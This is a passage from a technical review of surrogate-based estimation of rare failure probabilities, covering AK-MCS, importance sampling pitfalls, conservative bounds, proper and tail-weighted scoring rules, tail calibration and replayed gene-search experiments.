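Both examples place at least half of the inputs exactly on the failure threshold, which is unusual. If g almost never equals zero, a small enough RMSE does guarantee an accurate failure probability, but the RMSE may have to be very small. In the one-in-a-million example, a prediction has the wrong sign only if its error is at least 1, so the chance of a wrong sign is at most the mean squared error. To guarantee the failure probability to within 10%, this bound requires an RMSE of about 0.0003.

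Li and Xiu's remedy is a hybrid of the surrogate and the true model:

1. Fit a surrogate g̃ and choose a margin γ.
2. Draw a large random sample of inputs and compute g̃ for each.
3. Count an input as a failure if g̃ is below −γ, and as safe if g̃ is above γ.
4. If g̃ is within γ of zero, run the true model and use its result.

The estimate is the share of inputs that count as failures. Apart from sampling noise, it can be wrong only because of inputs where g̃ is more than γ from zero and has the wrong sign. At such an input, the error e = g̃ − g must be larger than γ. Every error larger than γ adds more than γᵖ to the average of |e|ᵖ, for any power p of at least 1, so

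|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ (average of |e|ᵖ) / γᵖ

With p = 2, the right-hand side is the mean squared error divided by γ². Guaranteeing the same relative error requires a smaller RMSE when failures are rarer. With γ = 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% of the true probability requires an RMSE of at most 0.01 if one case in ten fails, 0.001 if one in a thousand fails, and 0.00003 if one in a million fails.

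The opening example comes fairly close to this worst-case bound. With γ = 0.5, the bound allows an error of 0.000004/0.25, or 16 in a million. The actual error is one in a million, or 100% of the true probability, because no prediction is within 0.5 of zero and the method never runs the true model. Raising γ to 1 makes the method run the true model on every input, which is plain Monte Carlo.

Li and Xiu acknowledge that engineers rarely know a surrogate's true error and so can't choose γ safely. Their alternative method sorts the inputs by how close g̃ is to zero and runs the true model on 100 at a time, starting with the closest. It stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

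In the test with the rarest failures of the four, about 0.36% of a million inputs failed. With a fifteenth-order polynomial as the surrogate, the method needed only 200 runs of the true model to get exactly the same answer as a million runs. With a fifth-order polynomial, it stopped after 1,000 runs because one batch had left the estimate unchanged, although many wrong predictions remained farther from zero. The resulting error was 0.25 percentage points, or 70% of the true value.

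### Spending the budget near the failure boundary

The hybrid method fits its surrogate once. An engineer can learn more from the same number of runs by refitting after each one and choosing the next input where the sign of g is most uncertain. A well-known version of this approach is AK-MCS, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011. The name stands for active learning with kriging (another name for Gaussian process prediction) and Monte Carlo simulation.

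AK-MCS draws a large random sample, fits a Gaussian process to the true results for a few of its points, and computes for every other point

U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x)

U is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the failure threshold. If the Gaussian process is right, the chance that the prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold is 16% at U = 1 and 2.3% at U = 2. The method runs the true model at the point with the lowest U, refits the Gaussian process, and repeats until every point has a U of at least 2.

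Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.1 ± 0.1 at one point and 2 ± 0.5 at another. The second prediction is five times as uncertain, so ordinary active learning would measure that point next. AK-MCS measures the first point, because its U is 1 and the second point's is 4. Whether g at the second point is 1.5 or 2.5 doesn't affect the failure probability.

Booth and Renganathan measure the same uncertainty with entropy. If q is the predicted chance of failure, the entropy is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½. Entropy ranks individual points exactly as U does. Always taking the highest-entropy point tends to produce tight clusters, so their designs for finding the boundary spread the points out.

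The starting points matter a lot. AK-MCS takes all its training points from the random sample. Booth and Renganathan tried a similar approach, starting with a random selection, but could not get reasonable results. Almost all the starting points were ordinary, safe inputs, and the surrogate was so inaccurate near the failures that the points later chosen with it didn't help. They instead start with points spread over the whole input space, including parts that rarely occur in use.

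They also found that searching for the boundary eventually does little to improve the estimate. In a test with a budget of 150 runs, the estimated failure probability was about as good after 100 runs as after 150. Their **two-stage design** therefore checks the estimate every ten runs and stops searching for the boundary when two successive changes are smaller than the Monte Carlo standard error. It uses the remaining runs on the points in the random sample with the highest entropy, where the true results replace the surrogate's predictions, much as in Li and Xiu's method.

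They tested the design on four functions, repeating each test 30 times:

| Test function | Inputs | True failure probability | Runs of the true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 0.000075 | 150 |
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.00019 | 300 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 0.00001 | 600 |
| Plateau | 4 | 0.00043 | 200 |

Using every run for the boundary search did about as well on Herbie and worse on the other three. For the Hartmann function, plain Monte Carlo would need about 10 million runs to get a standard error of 10%, compared with a few hundred for this method. However, these functions are smooth or fairly simple, have at most six inputs, and always give the same output for the same input. Booth and Renganathan say their approach would need changes for a noisy system, because one run would no longer be enough to tell whether an input fails.

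Fitting a separate surrogate near the boundary can also improve accuracy there. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, divide the input space into pieces, with smaller pieces where the function is harder to fit, and use a simple polynomial in each. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, fit one polynomial to the whole space and use it to find a buffer zone where its predictions are close to zero. They then run the true model at selected points in that zone and fit a local polynomial, which replaces the global one there.

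| Test | True failure probability | Error, global surrogate | Error, with local surrogate | Runs, global + local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 14.6% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5 + 6 |
| Two inputs | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 40 + 17 |
| Four inputs | 1% | 3.0% | 0.01% | 70 + 56 |
| Four inputs, stricter threshold | 0.1% | 49.5% | under 1% | 70 + 56 |

The errors are percentages of the true failure probability. On the two-input test, Gaymann and colleagues also gave Li and Xiu's method 17 runs in the buffer zone. Its estimates varied about 14 times as much as those of their own method, because it used each run only for its own result, not to improve the surrogate.

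The last two rows are the clearest evidence that average error is a poor guide to error in the failure probability. Both tests simulate the chemistry around a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and count a case as failed if an indicator of heating exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold shifts g by a constant, which doesn't change the average error of a polynomial fitted to the same runs. But raising the threshold to make failure ten times rarer increased the error in the failure probability from 3% to 49.5%. The researchers plot one set of 70 training runs for the rarer failure, and it contains no failures.

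The local surrogate corrected this with only 56 more runs. This was possible because the global surrogate was good enough to show where the boundary was, even though its training data contained no failures.

### Failure regions that the surrogate misses

All of these methods look for failures near the boundary that the surrogate already predicts. They can miss a separate failure region completely.

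Suppose the surrogate predicts 1 ± 0.2 throughout part of the input space, but g is −1 in a small pocket there. The prediction is wrong by 2 in the pocket, ten times the surrogate's standard deviation. U is 5, which corresponds to a one-in-3.5-million chance that the predicted sign is wrong, so AK-MCS stops without running the true model in the pocket. Li and Xiu's method doesn't run it there either if γ is below 1.

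Booth and Renganathan require at least ten observed failures before the boundary search can end. This prevents the search from stopping before it has found any failures, but all ten can come from the same region. For the wing, they ran the whole procedure twice with different starting points, using 500 runs each time. They took the agreement between the two estimates, 0.000337 and 0.000343, as a sign that the procedure works.

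The agreement between the two searches makes it less likely that unlucky starting points caused an error, but two searches that miss the same region will also agree. Each search started with 100 points. If those points had been chosen uniformly at random, there would be an 82% chance that both sets missed a failure region covering 0.1% of the input space. Including such a region could double the estimate if its inputs are about a third as common in use as the average input.

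The boundary search can handle the Herbie function's four separate failure regions because a smooth function of two inputs leaves little room for an undetected region. Gaymann and colleagues' current method assumes only one region, and they suggest clustering to handle several. Clustering could separate failure regions that the surrogate already predicts, but it would not reveal one that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

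### How importance sampling works, and how it can mislead

Importance sampling seems to offer a way around the surrogate's errors. It makes failures common in the test and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a distribution with density q(x) in which failures are common.
2. Draw n inputs from it and run the true model on each.
3. Give each failing input the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its density in use.
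4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

If an input is a thousand times as common in the test as in use, each failure there counts for a thousandth. The average contribution of one draw is

∫ over failures of [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ over failures of p(x) dx

which is the true failure probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

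For example, suppose a system has one input, x, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and fails when x is 4 or more. The failure probability is 0.000032. If x is drawn instead from a Gaussian with the same variance centred on 4, about half the draws fail, and each failure gets the weight exp(8 − 4x). A thousand draws give a standard error of about 7% of the true value. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 7 million draws to reach the same standard error.

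A surrogate can help choose the importance-sampling distribution q. The engineer uses the surrogate to predict which inputs in a large random sample cause failure, fits a mixture of Gaussians to those inputs, and draws new inputs from the mixture. Only results from the true model enter the final estimate, so the surrogate's errors don't bias it. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) recommends combining surrogates with importance sampling for this reason. The same importance-sampling correction applies to language models, with prompts or outputs in place of physical inputs.

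But "correct on average" can be a very weak guarantee. Suppose the system in the example also fails when the input is −3.5 or less, and the surrogate misses this. This second failure region has a probability of 0.000233, which brings the total failure probability to 0.000264. The engineer still draws from the Gaussian centred on 4, which produces an input below −3.5 about three times in 100 trillion draws. A thousand draws will almost certainly give an estimate near 0.000032, about an eighth of the true value, and the apparent standard error will still be 7%.

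The estimate is still unbiased. If a draw landed in the other region, its weight would be at least 3.6 billion, and the estimated probability from a thousand draws would be over three million. These overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but they are too rare to see in practice. The apparent error is calculated from the observed weights, so it can't include a weight that hasn't occurred.

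Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this. As failures in such an example become more extreme, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the apparent one very probably grows far more slowly. They also show the problem in a test with two inputs and a failure region with two important parts. Cross-entropy, a standard method, gradually moves its sampling distribution towards the failures it has found. With a single Gaussian, it found only one of the two parts, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. It worked well with a mixture of two Gaussians, but an engineer wouldn't normally know in advance that two were enough.

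One defence is to sample from a wider distribution. In the one-input example, tripling the standard deviation of the original Gaussian puts about 9% of the draws in the upper failure region and 12% in the lower one. A thousand draws are then enough to estimate the total failure probability to within about 15%.

This method needs many more draws when there are many inputs. Tripling the standard deviation of one more input multiplies the average squared weight by 2.2, even if that input has no effect on failure. Doing so for twenty irrelevant inputs would multiply the number of draws needed by about 6 million.

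Another defence is to take a tenth of the draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the absurd overestimates disappear. But if a thousand draws included only a hundred from the original distribution, and none of those revealed a new failure region, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the probability of such regions. That is more than a hundred times the total in the example.

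Importance sampling can be unreliable even when it misses no failure region. In Booth and Renganathan's tests, the median estimate from the surrogate-guided version was usually close to the true value, but the estimates varied more than those of any other method. With at most a few hundred runs, the result depends heavily on the fitted mixture. Fitting the mixture to every input that might plausibly fail, instead of only to the predicted failures, didn't clearly help.

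### Upper bounds instead of estimates

For safety, overestimating the failure probability is usually better than underestimating it, so Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound. It assumes **orthogonal monotonicity**, meaning that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every respect also fails.

Suppose a structure faces wind and snow, and engineers find that it survives a wind load of 3 and a snow load of 2. If lowering a load never causes a failure, the structure also survives every combination of wind up to 3 and snow up to 2. Each safe run therefore proves that a whole rectangle of loads is safe. Deep-PrAE treats everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure. This region contains every actual failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability.

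The method then estimates the probability of the larger set by importance sampling. Since the set's exact shape is known, the method can search for every locally most likely point and centre a Gaussian on each one, so it doesn't overlook part of the set. The rectangles' jagged outline has too many corners for this search, so Deep-PrAE fits a neural network with a smoother boundary. It adjusts the network's threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. A poor network makes the bound higher than necessary but does not invalidate it.

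In the two-input test, where the failure probability could be as low as 4 in a trillion trillion, the bound was always above the true value. Using the rectangles directly gave bounds up to a hundred times higher. In a simulation of an automated car following a human driver, the rectangles required 5,644 Gaussians, while the network required 42. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

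The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption, and Arief and colleagues describe the driving example as only close to satisfying it. Many systems don't satisfy it at all. For example, a bridge may resonate dangerously at one wind speed and be safe at a higher one. Under the assumption, a safe run at the higher speed would imply that the dangerous speed was also safe, so the upper bound could be too low. For text prompts, it isn't clear what "more extreme in every respect" would mean. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further, but its aim is still to bound the probability rather than estimate it.

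*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews the wider search for such bounds. Bousquet works at the French electricity company EDF, whose systems include nuclear plants. Many surrogate methods have a proof that their estimates converge to the true probability as the number of runs grows. Bousquet argues that such a proof won't satisfy the authorities who certify these systems, because nobody can tell whether a few hundred time-consuming runs are enough. A useful result would be an upper bound that holds for the number of runs actually made and is less than ten times the true probability.

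One approach uses a Gaussian process to find a **conservative safe set**, a set of inputs that has a high probability, such as 95%, of lying entirely within the true safe region. Every input outside the set is treated as a possible failure. Requiring the whole set to be safe with 95% probability is much stricter than requiring this of each input separately. With separate guarantees, up to 5% of the inputs in the set could fail, which is far too many when the failure probability being estimated is one in a million.

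The stricter version worked well in problems with few inputs, but it took about 200 runs for an industrial example with only two inputs. It also depends on the Gaussian process being right. If the process assumes too much smoothness, the pocket from the earlier example can fall inside the "safe" set. Bousquet concludes that it is still hard to get guarantees strong enough for certification from surrogates.

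### Why a probability takes more than a search

Optimisation tolerates more surrogate error than estimating a failure probability does, because it needs only one good answer. If two recipes are equally good, finding either is enough. A failure probability is a sum over all failure regions. Suppose three separate regions have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 in a million. A search for any one failure can stop once it finds the largest region, but a probability estimate based on that region alone is 40% too low.

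The errors that harm optimisation also differ from those that harm estimates of failure probability. Adding 10 to every prediction caused no regret in the recipe example, but if g runs from −1 to 1, adding 10 to a surrogate of g removes every predicted failure. Predicting −1 where g is −50 has no effect on the estimated failure probability, which depends on where the boundary of the failure region lies. The same error could badly mislead a search for the most severe failure, because that search would go deep into the region.

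Errors near the boundary can also cancel out if false alarms are as likely as missed failures, as happened with surrogate A. Parts of the boundary that inputs rarely reach need less accuracy, because they add little to the total. Buckingham and colleagues use this to search for the most reliable design when manufacturing errors randomly alter each item. Their methods concentrate on the failure boundary near promising designs. On many test problems, they beat earlier methods, which explored the whole boundary evenly.

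But even this search has to track more than the nearest failure point. With two design quantities, the best design typically has three equally likely failure points, and with d quantities it has d + 1. If there were only one, moving away from it would give a more reliable design. A search that tracked only one failure point, as FORM does, could move the design towards failures on another side.

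## Statistical rules for scoring predictions of rare cases

A useless surrogate can look excellent if a tester who cares only about failures measures its error just on the cases that turned out to fail.

Suppose failures occur in 1% of cases. Forecaster A always predicts a 1% chance of failure, and forecaster B always predicts 99%. Log loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. On the actual failures, A's log loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and B's is −ln 0.99, or 0.01. B scores far better, even though 99% of its alarms are false and its predictions are no more informative than A's about which cases will fail.

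People often judge forecasts only after a disaster, so predicting disaster every time is a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. In a milder example from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a shop checks its sales forecast only when the strawberries sell out by midday. A forecaster who knows this should exaggerate expected sales, because nobody checks the forecast on other days.

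Even a perfect forecaster looks bad under this kind of selection. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. But when the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, because extreme outcomes usually owe a lot to noise. An "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast therefore does better on the extreme cases:

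| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Same forecast every time | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

Lower scores are better in every column. The last two columns show remedies that also focus on the highest 5% but rank the perfect forecaster first.

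The dilemma disappears when there is little noise, so it matters most for failures that are hard to predict. It also matters more for estimating probabilities than for choosing the best option, because the extremist ranks all cases in the same order as the perfect forecaster and so would make the same choice, with the same regret. A log-likelihood computed only on the top 1% of genes has the same weakness, because it favours surrogates that predict too high. It can still be informative if nobody trained or selected the surrogates to do well on it.

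### Scores that make honesty the best strategy

A scoring rule is **proper** if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Let S be a penalty, G the forecaster's belief about the outcome Y, and F any other forecast. The rule is proper if

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G

Log loss on all cases is proper. A forecaster who believes that the chance of failure is p but reports q has an expected loss of

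−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest at q = p. With p = 1%, the honest report of 1% has an expected loss of 0.056, and a report of 2% has 0.059. Scoring only the failures removes the second term. The remaining term, −p ln q, is lowest at q = 100%, whatever the forecaster believes.

The same thing happens with any proper score if the tester gives more weight to cases with extreme outcomes. The remedies keep every case and change what the forecaster has to predict about it.

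**Threshold-weighted scores** apply to outcomes on a scale, such as a harm rating from 0 to 10. Let F(z) be the predicted probability of a rating of z or lower, and y the actual rating. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighted versions of a standard score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The threshold-weighted version is

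twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the rating was z or lower and 0 otherwise. Setting w(z) to 1 above a rating of 8 and to 0 below it means that only predictions about ratings above 8 count. But they count for every case. If a response gets a rating of 2, a forecaster who gave it a high chance of exceeding 8 still pays a penalty.

When the only outcomes are failure and no failure, there is one threshold, and the score is the squared error of the predicted probability. This score averages 0.0099 for A and 0.97 for B.

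Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed weighting quantiles of the forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers this generally less useful, because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.

**Censored likelihood** comes from Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*. If the outcome falls in the region of interest, the penalty is the usual log loss. If it falls outside, the only thing that counts is the probability the forecaster gave to its being outside. With f(y) as the predicted probability (or density) of the actual outcome and P as the predicted probability of the whole region, the penalty is

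−ln f(y) if y is in the region, and −ln(1 − P) if it is not

In the opening example, the region is "failure". A's penalty is 4.6 in 1% of cases and 0.01 in the other 99%, for an average of 0.056. B's penalty is 0.01 in that 1% and 4.6 in the other 99%, for an average of 4.56, so A scores better.

With only two possible outcomes, the censored score is the ordinary log loss on all cases. Censoring makes a difference when failures vary in severity. Suppose a forecaster gives a response a 70% chance of being harmless, 25% of being mildly harmful, 4% of being seriously harmful and 1% of being catastrophic, and the region of interest is "serious or worse". The penalty is 4.6 if the response is catastrophic and 3.2 if it is seriously harmful. If it is mildly harmful or harmless, the penalty is −ln 0.95 = 0.05, so the forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing between those two outcomes.

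A related score, conditional likelihood, uses f(y)/P for outcomes in the region and ignores the rest. It measures how well a forecast divides probability among the failures, but not whether the total probability of failure is right. The score is zero for both A and B because there is only one kind of failure. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) gives a general way to repair such scores by adding a proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region. Adding log loss to conditional likelihood gives censored likelihood.

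*Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), an earlier version of Diks and colleagues' paper, tested these scores on 10,000 simulated series of 2,000 draws from a Gaussian. The region of interest was everything below −2.5, which contains about 12 of the 2,000 draws in each series. Log loss on those draws alone almost always gave a better score to a rival distribution with too much probability in the tails than to the true one. Conditional and censored likelihood both gave the true distribution the better score, and censored likelihood was better at detecting that the rival was wrong.

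Another remedy is to **define the region by its inputs** before testing and apply an ordinary proper score to every case in it. This keeps the harmless cases in the region, so a forecaster that overstates the danger is penalised for false alarms.

### A dispute about record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a leading physics-based model forecast unprecedented weather better than AI models did. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this difference comes from how the models were compared. The earlier studies mostly used AI models trained to minimise squared error, which predict the average of the possible temperatures. The physics-based forecast is a single simulated future, which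 can be much hotter than that average. Scoring only the cases where a record fell favours the simulated future, much as it favoured the extremist.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared probability forecasts. They set the record thresholds using temperatures from 1979 to 2017 and scored every case in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. Three days ahead, two AI models' predicted probabilities of record heat had squared errors 24% and 21% lower than those of the physics-based ensemble (a set of simulations with slightly different starting points).

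The ranking also depended on which data were treated as the truth. One standard dataset contained 622,799 records and another 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models clearly did better on the second dataset, while results on the first were mixed. The AI models also did better on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% and 7% in forecasts three days ahead. Two judges of an AI system's output could similarly disagree about which responses are dangerous, and a proper score wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

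### Calibration in the tail

Errors in very small probabilities can have almost no effect on a proper score. Suppose the true failure probability is one in 10,000 and a surrogate predicts one in a million. This hundredfold error raises the average log loss by only 0.0004. Parulekar and Liu designed a separate loss for tiny probabilities. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, note that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and that weighted scores have the same limit.

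They propose checking **tail calibration**, meaning whether predictions about outcomes above a high threshold t match what happens. It has two parts. The **occurrence ratio** compares how many outcomes exceeded the threshold with how many the forecasts predicted:

occurrence ratio = (number of cases with yᵢ > t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

In the one-in-10,000 example, this ratio would be about 100, given enough tests. In Wessel and colleagues' data, the physics-based ensemble's ratio for record heat was 1.48, so records were 48% more common than the ensemble predicted. The better AI model's ratio was about 0.97.

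The **severity** check takes each case above the threshold and calculates where it fell within the predicted tail:

zᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))

A value of 0.9 means that the forecast gave 90% of its tail probability to outcomes milder than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values cluster near 1, the failures are worse than predicted.

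Good calibration over all outcomes doesn't guarantee good calibration in the tail. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) simulated two equally common groups of cases whose errors cancelled out overall. A standard correction method therefore had nothing to correct and left an average tail error of 6.5 percentage points. Correcting the tail separately reduced this to 3.6. On eight real datasets, with the threshold at the top 10% of outcomes, an ordinary neural network had an average tail error of 17.4 points. The standard correction lowered it to 16.5 and the tail correction to 13.6.

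Other methods address the same problem. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail errors during training, and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, corrects finished forecasts separately for different ranges of outcomes. Gaussian processes may need such corrections too. Pion and Vazquez (2025) show in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* that a standard way of fitting them can give accurate predictions with unreliable uncertainty estimates. Both Bayesian optimisation and AK-MCS rely on those estimates.

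Calibration alone is not enough, because forecaster A is uninformative yet has an occurrence ratio of exactly 1. Allen and colleagues detect such forecasts by dividing the cases into groups, using information available beforehand, and checking the ratio in each group. Suppose 90% of prompts fail 0.1% of the time and the other 10% fail 9.1% of the time. The overall rate is still 1%, but A's occurrence ratio is 0.1 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

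### Which region to score

The ways of marking out a region need different knowledge and have different loopholes:

| How the tester marks the region | What the tester must know first | What earns a good score | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By input, with a proper score | Which inputs can lead to failure | Accurate probabilities inside the region | Leave difficult inputs out of the region |
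| By true outcome, scoring only the failures | A definition of failure and the result of every case | High predicted probabilities of failure | Predict failure every time |
| By true outcome, with a proper weighted score on all cases | The same | Accurate probabilities of failure | Predict no failures if the test set is too small to contain any |
| By the surrogate's own prediction, with a proper score | A cutoff for the prediction | Accurate probabilities on the flagged cases | Flag only the obvious cases, or none |

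Lerch and colleagues found that when no test case falls in the region, the weighted scores give the best score to whichever forecast assigns the region the lowest probability. With a failure rate of 1%, a test set of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, a forecaster who always predicts 0% would beat A. A single failure would reverse the result, because a 0% forecast would then have an infinite log loss.

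Selecting cases by prediction doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma. If a well-calibrated surrogate gives a group of cases a 30% chance of failure, about 30% of them will fail. But two surrogates usually flag different cases, so their scores aren't comparable. It is fairer to score both on every case that either one flags, plus a random sample of the rest to look for failures that both missed.

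### Precision and recall

A tester who wants to find individual failures can count them directly. Suppose the budget allows k tests, and the tester runs the k cases that the surrogate rates most likely to fail. **Precision** is the share of these k cases that fail, and **recall** is the share of all failures in the pool that are among them. Zhang (2025) plots precision against recall for forecasts of record temperatures and winds.

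Without a fixed budget, recall and precision are each easy to inflate. Forecaster B gets 100% recall by flagging everything, but its precision is 1%. A surrogate that flags one certain failure has 100% precision but may miss hundreds of others.

With a fixed budget and the same pool, precision and recall rank surrogates in the same order, because both are the number of failures found divided by a constant. Reporting both is still useful because either one alone can be misleading about how well the search went. With 100 tests and only 10 failures in the pool, a perfect surrogate has a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%. With 1,000 failures in the pool, it has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, and 900 failures remain unfound.

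Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing the total number of failures. Suppose a tester runs the top 100 cases from a pool of 10,000 and finds 60 failures, so precision is 60%. The tester then runs a random 300 of the other 9,900 cases and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of those 9,900 cases, or 99, could be failures. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 38% to 100%.

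### The cost of a narrow region

A narrow region contains few test cases, so any score computed on it is noisy. If individual losses have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average over n cases is s/√n. In a test set of 2,000 cases, 1% is 20 cases:

- all 2,000 cases: s/√2,000 = 0.022s
- the 1% region: s/√20 = 0.22s

For the same spread of losses, the standard error of the average loss is ten times as large with the region's 20 cases as with 2,000. If the errors are Gaussian, the standard error of the RMSE is about 16% of the RMSE with 20 cases and 1.6% with 2,000.

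Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 16 of the 20 outcomes in the region, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A second surrogate that gets 18 right scores 10 points higher, a difference of only two cases. Scoring both surrogates on the same 20 cases removes some of the noise, but rarely enough to show which is better.

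Tail corrections have the same problem. In Shahroudi and Kull's method, the error in the estimated severity curve is at most about 1.36/√m with 95% confidence, where m is the number of cases above the threshold. With 20 such cases, the limit is about 30 percentage points. In their simulations with very few cases above the threshold, correcting the forecasts sometimes made them worse unless the correction was weakened.

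Because of this noise, a score that focuses on the region isn't always the best way to identify the better forecast there. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identified the better of two forecasts, weighted scores had little or no overall advantage over ordinary log loss, which uses every case, and at extreme thresholds they sometimes gave the worse forecast the better score. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* is more favourable, and reports that a generalised form of censoring makes such comparisons more powerful. An ordinary score is probably the better choice when a surrogate's errors in the tail resemble its errors elsewhere, but it can't reveal a problem that exists only in the tail.

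A tester can reduce the noise by widening the region, but the score then includes less relevant cases. Diks and colleagues also allow a gradual boundary, so that cases just outside the region get partial weight. Collecting more cases is the surest solution, but the number of runs required depends on how the tester defines the region. Reducing the standard error from 9 points to 2 takes 400 cases in the region. If the region is a set of inputs, the tester can choose 400 of them and run only those, but if it is the most harmful 1% of outcomes, finding 400 by random testing takes about 40,000 runs.

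## Experiments on optimisation and active learning with known answers

Theorems can show how a search might go wrong but not how often it does, so researchers replay searches on datasets in which every candidate has already been measured. The search program receives a candidate's result only after choosing it, as it would in a laboratory. Because the researchers know which candidate is best, they can calculate the regret exactly and compare it with the surrogate's error in any region. They can also repeat a search many times from different starting points, since replaying it requires no new measurements.

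Testing against known answers only works for lists of candidates short enough to measure completely, or for invented functions. It also treats the recorded results as the truth, although real measurements contain noise.

### Searching for genes

In BioBO, Li and colleagues replayed searches on GeneDisco, a public collection of five experiments. In each, biologists disabled one gene at a time across the genome and measured how the cells changed. Two measured how much of a signalling protein human immune cells made, interferon-gamma in one and interleukin-2 (IL-2) in the other.

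Each replayed search tested 400 of roughly 10,000 genes, in 20 rounds of 20. The measure of success was recall, the share of the top genes that the search found.

The surrogate was a small neural network. To estimate its uncertainty, Li and colleagues ran it 100 times for each gene, switching off a random half of its internal units each time, and used the mean and spread of the predictions. The network's input was a list of numbers describing the gene. One description, called Achilles, records how much various cancer cells depend on the gene. Another encodes known relationships between genes, and a third is a language model's embedding of text about the gene.

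Combining all three descriptions improved the search. For interferon-gamma, random selection found 5.0% of the top genes, the upper confidence bound (UCB) with Achilles alone found 7.7%, and UCB with all three found 10.0%. For IL-2, the figures were about 5%, 14.3% and 17.4%.

Li and colleagues calculated the surrogate's log-likelihood on held-out genes. Combining the descriptions improved it on the genes with the largest measured effects but not over all the test genes, so better average accuracy doesn't explain why the extra information helped.

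They then calculated how strongly log-likelihood correlated with recall. The table shows the results without combined descriptions, for UCB and two other acquisition functions. Expected improvement picks the candidate with the largest average gain over the best result so far. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the true function from the surrogate and picks the best candidate under that version.

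| Search method | All test genes | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon-gamma, UCB | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Interferon-gamma, expected improvement | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Interferon-gamma, Thompson sampling | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Interferon-gamma, random selection | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| IL-2, UCB | −0.14 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| IL-2, expected improvement | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
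| IL-2, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| IL-2, random selection | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Log-likelihood over all genes barely predicts how well a guided search will do. Li and colleagues explain that most genes have little effect when disabled, so these genes dominate the average, while the search depends on the few with large effects. Results were similar on the other three datasets and with RMSE. On four of the five datasets, recall had its highest rank correlation with log-likelihood on the top 1%.

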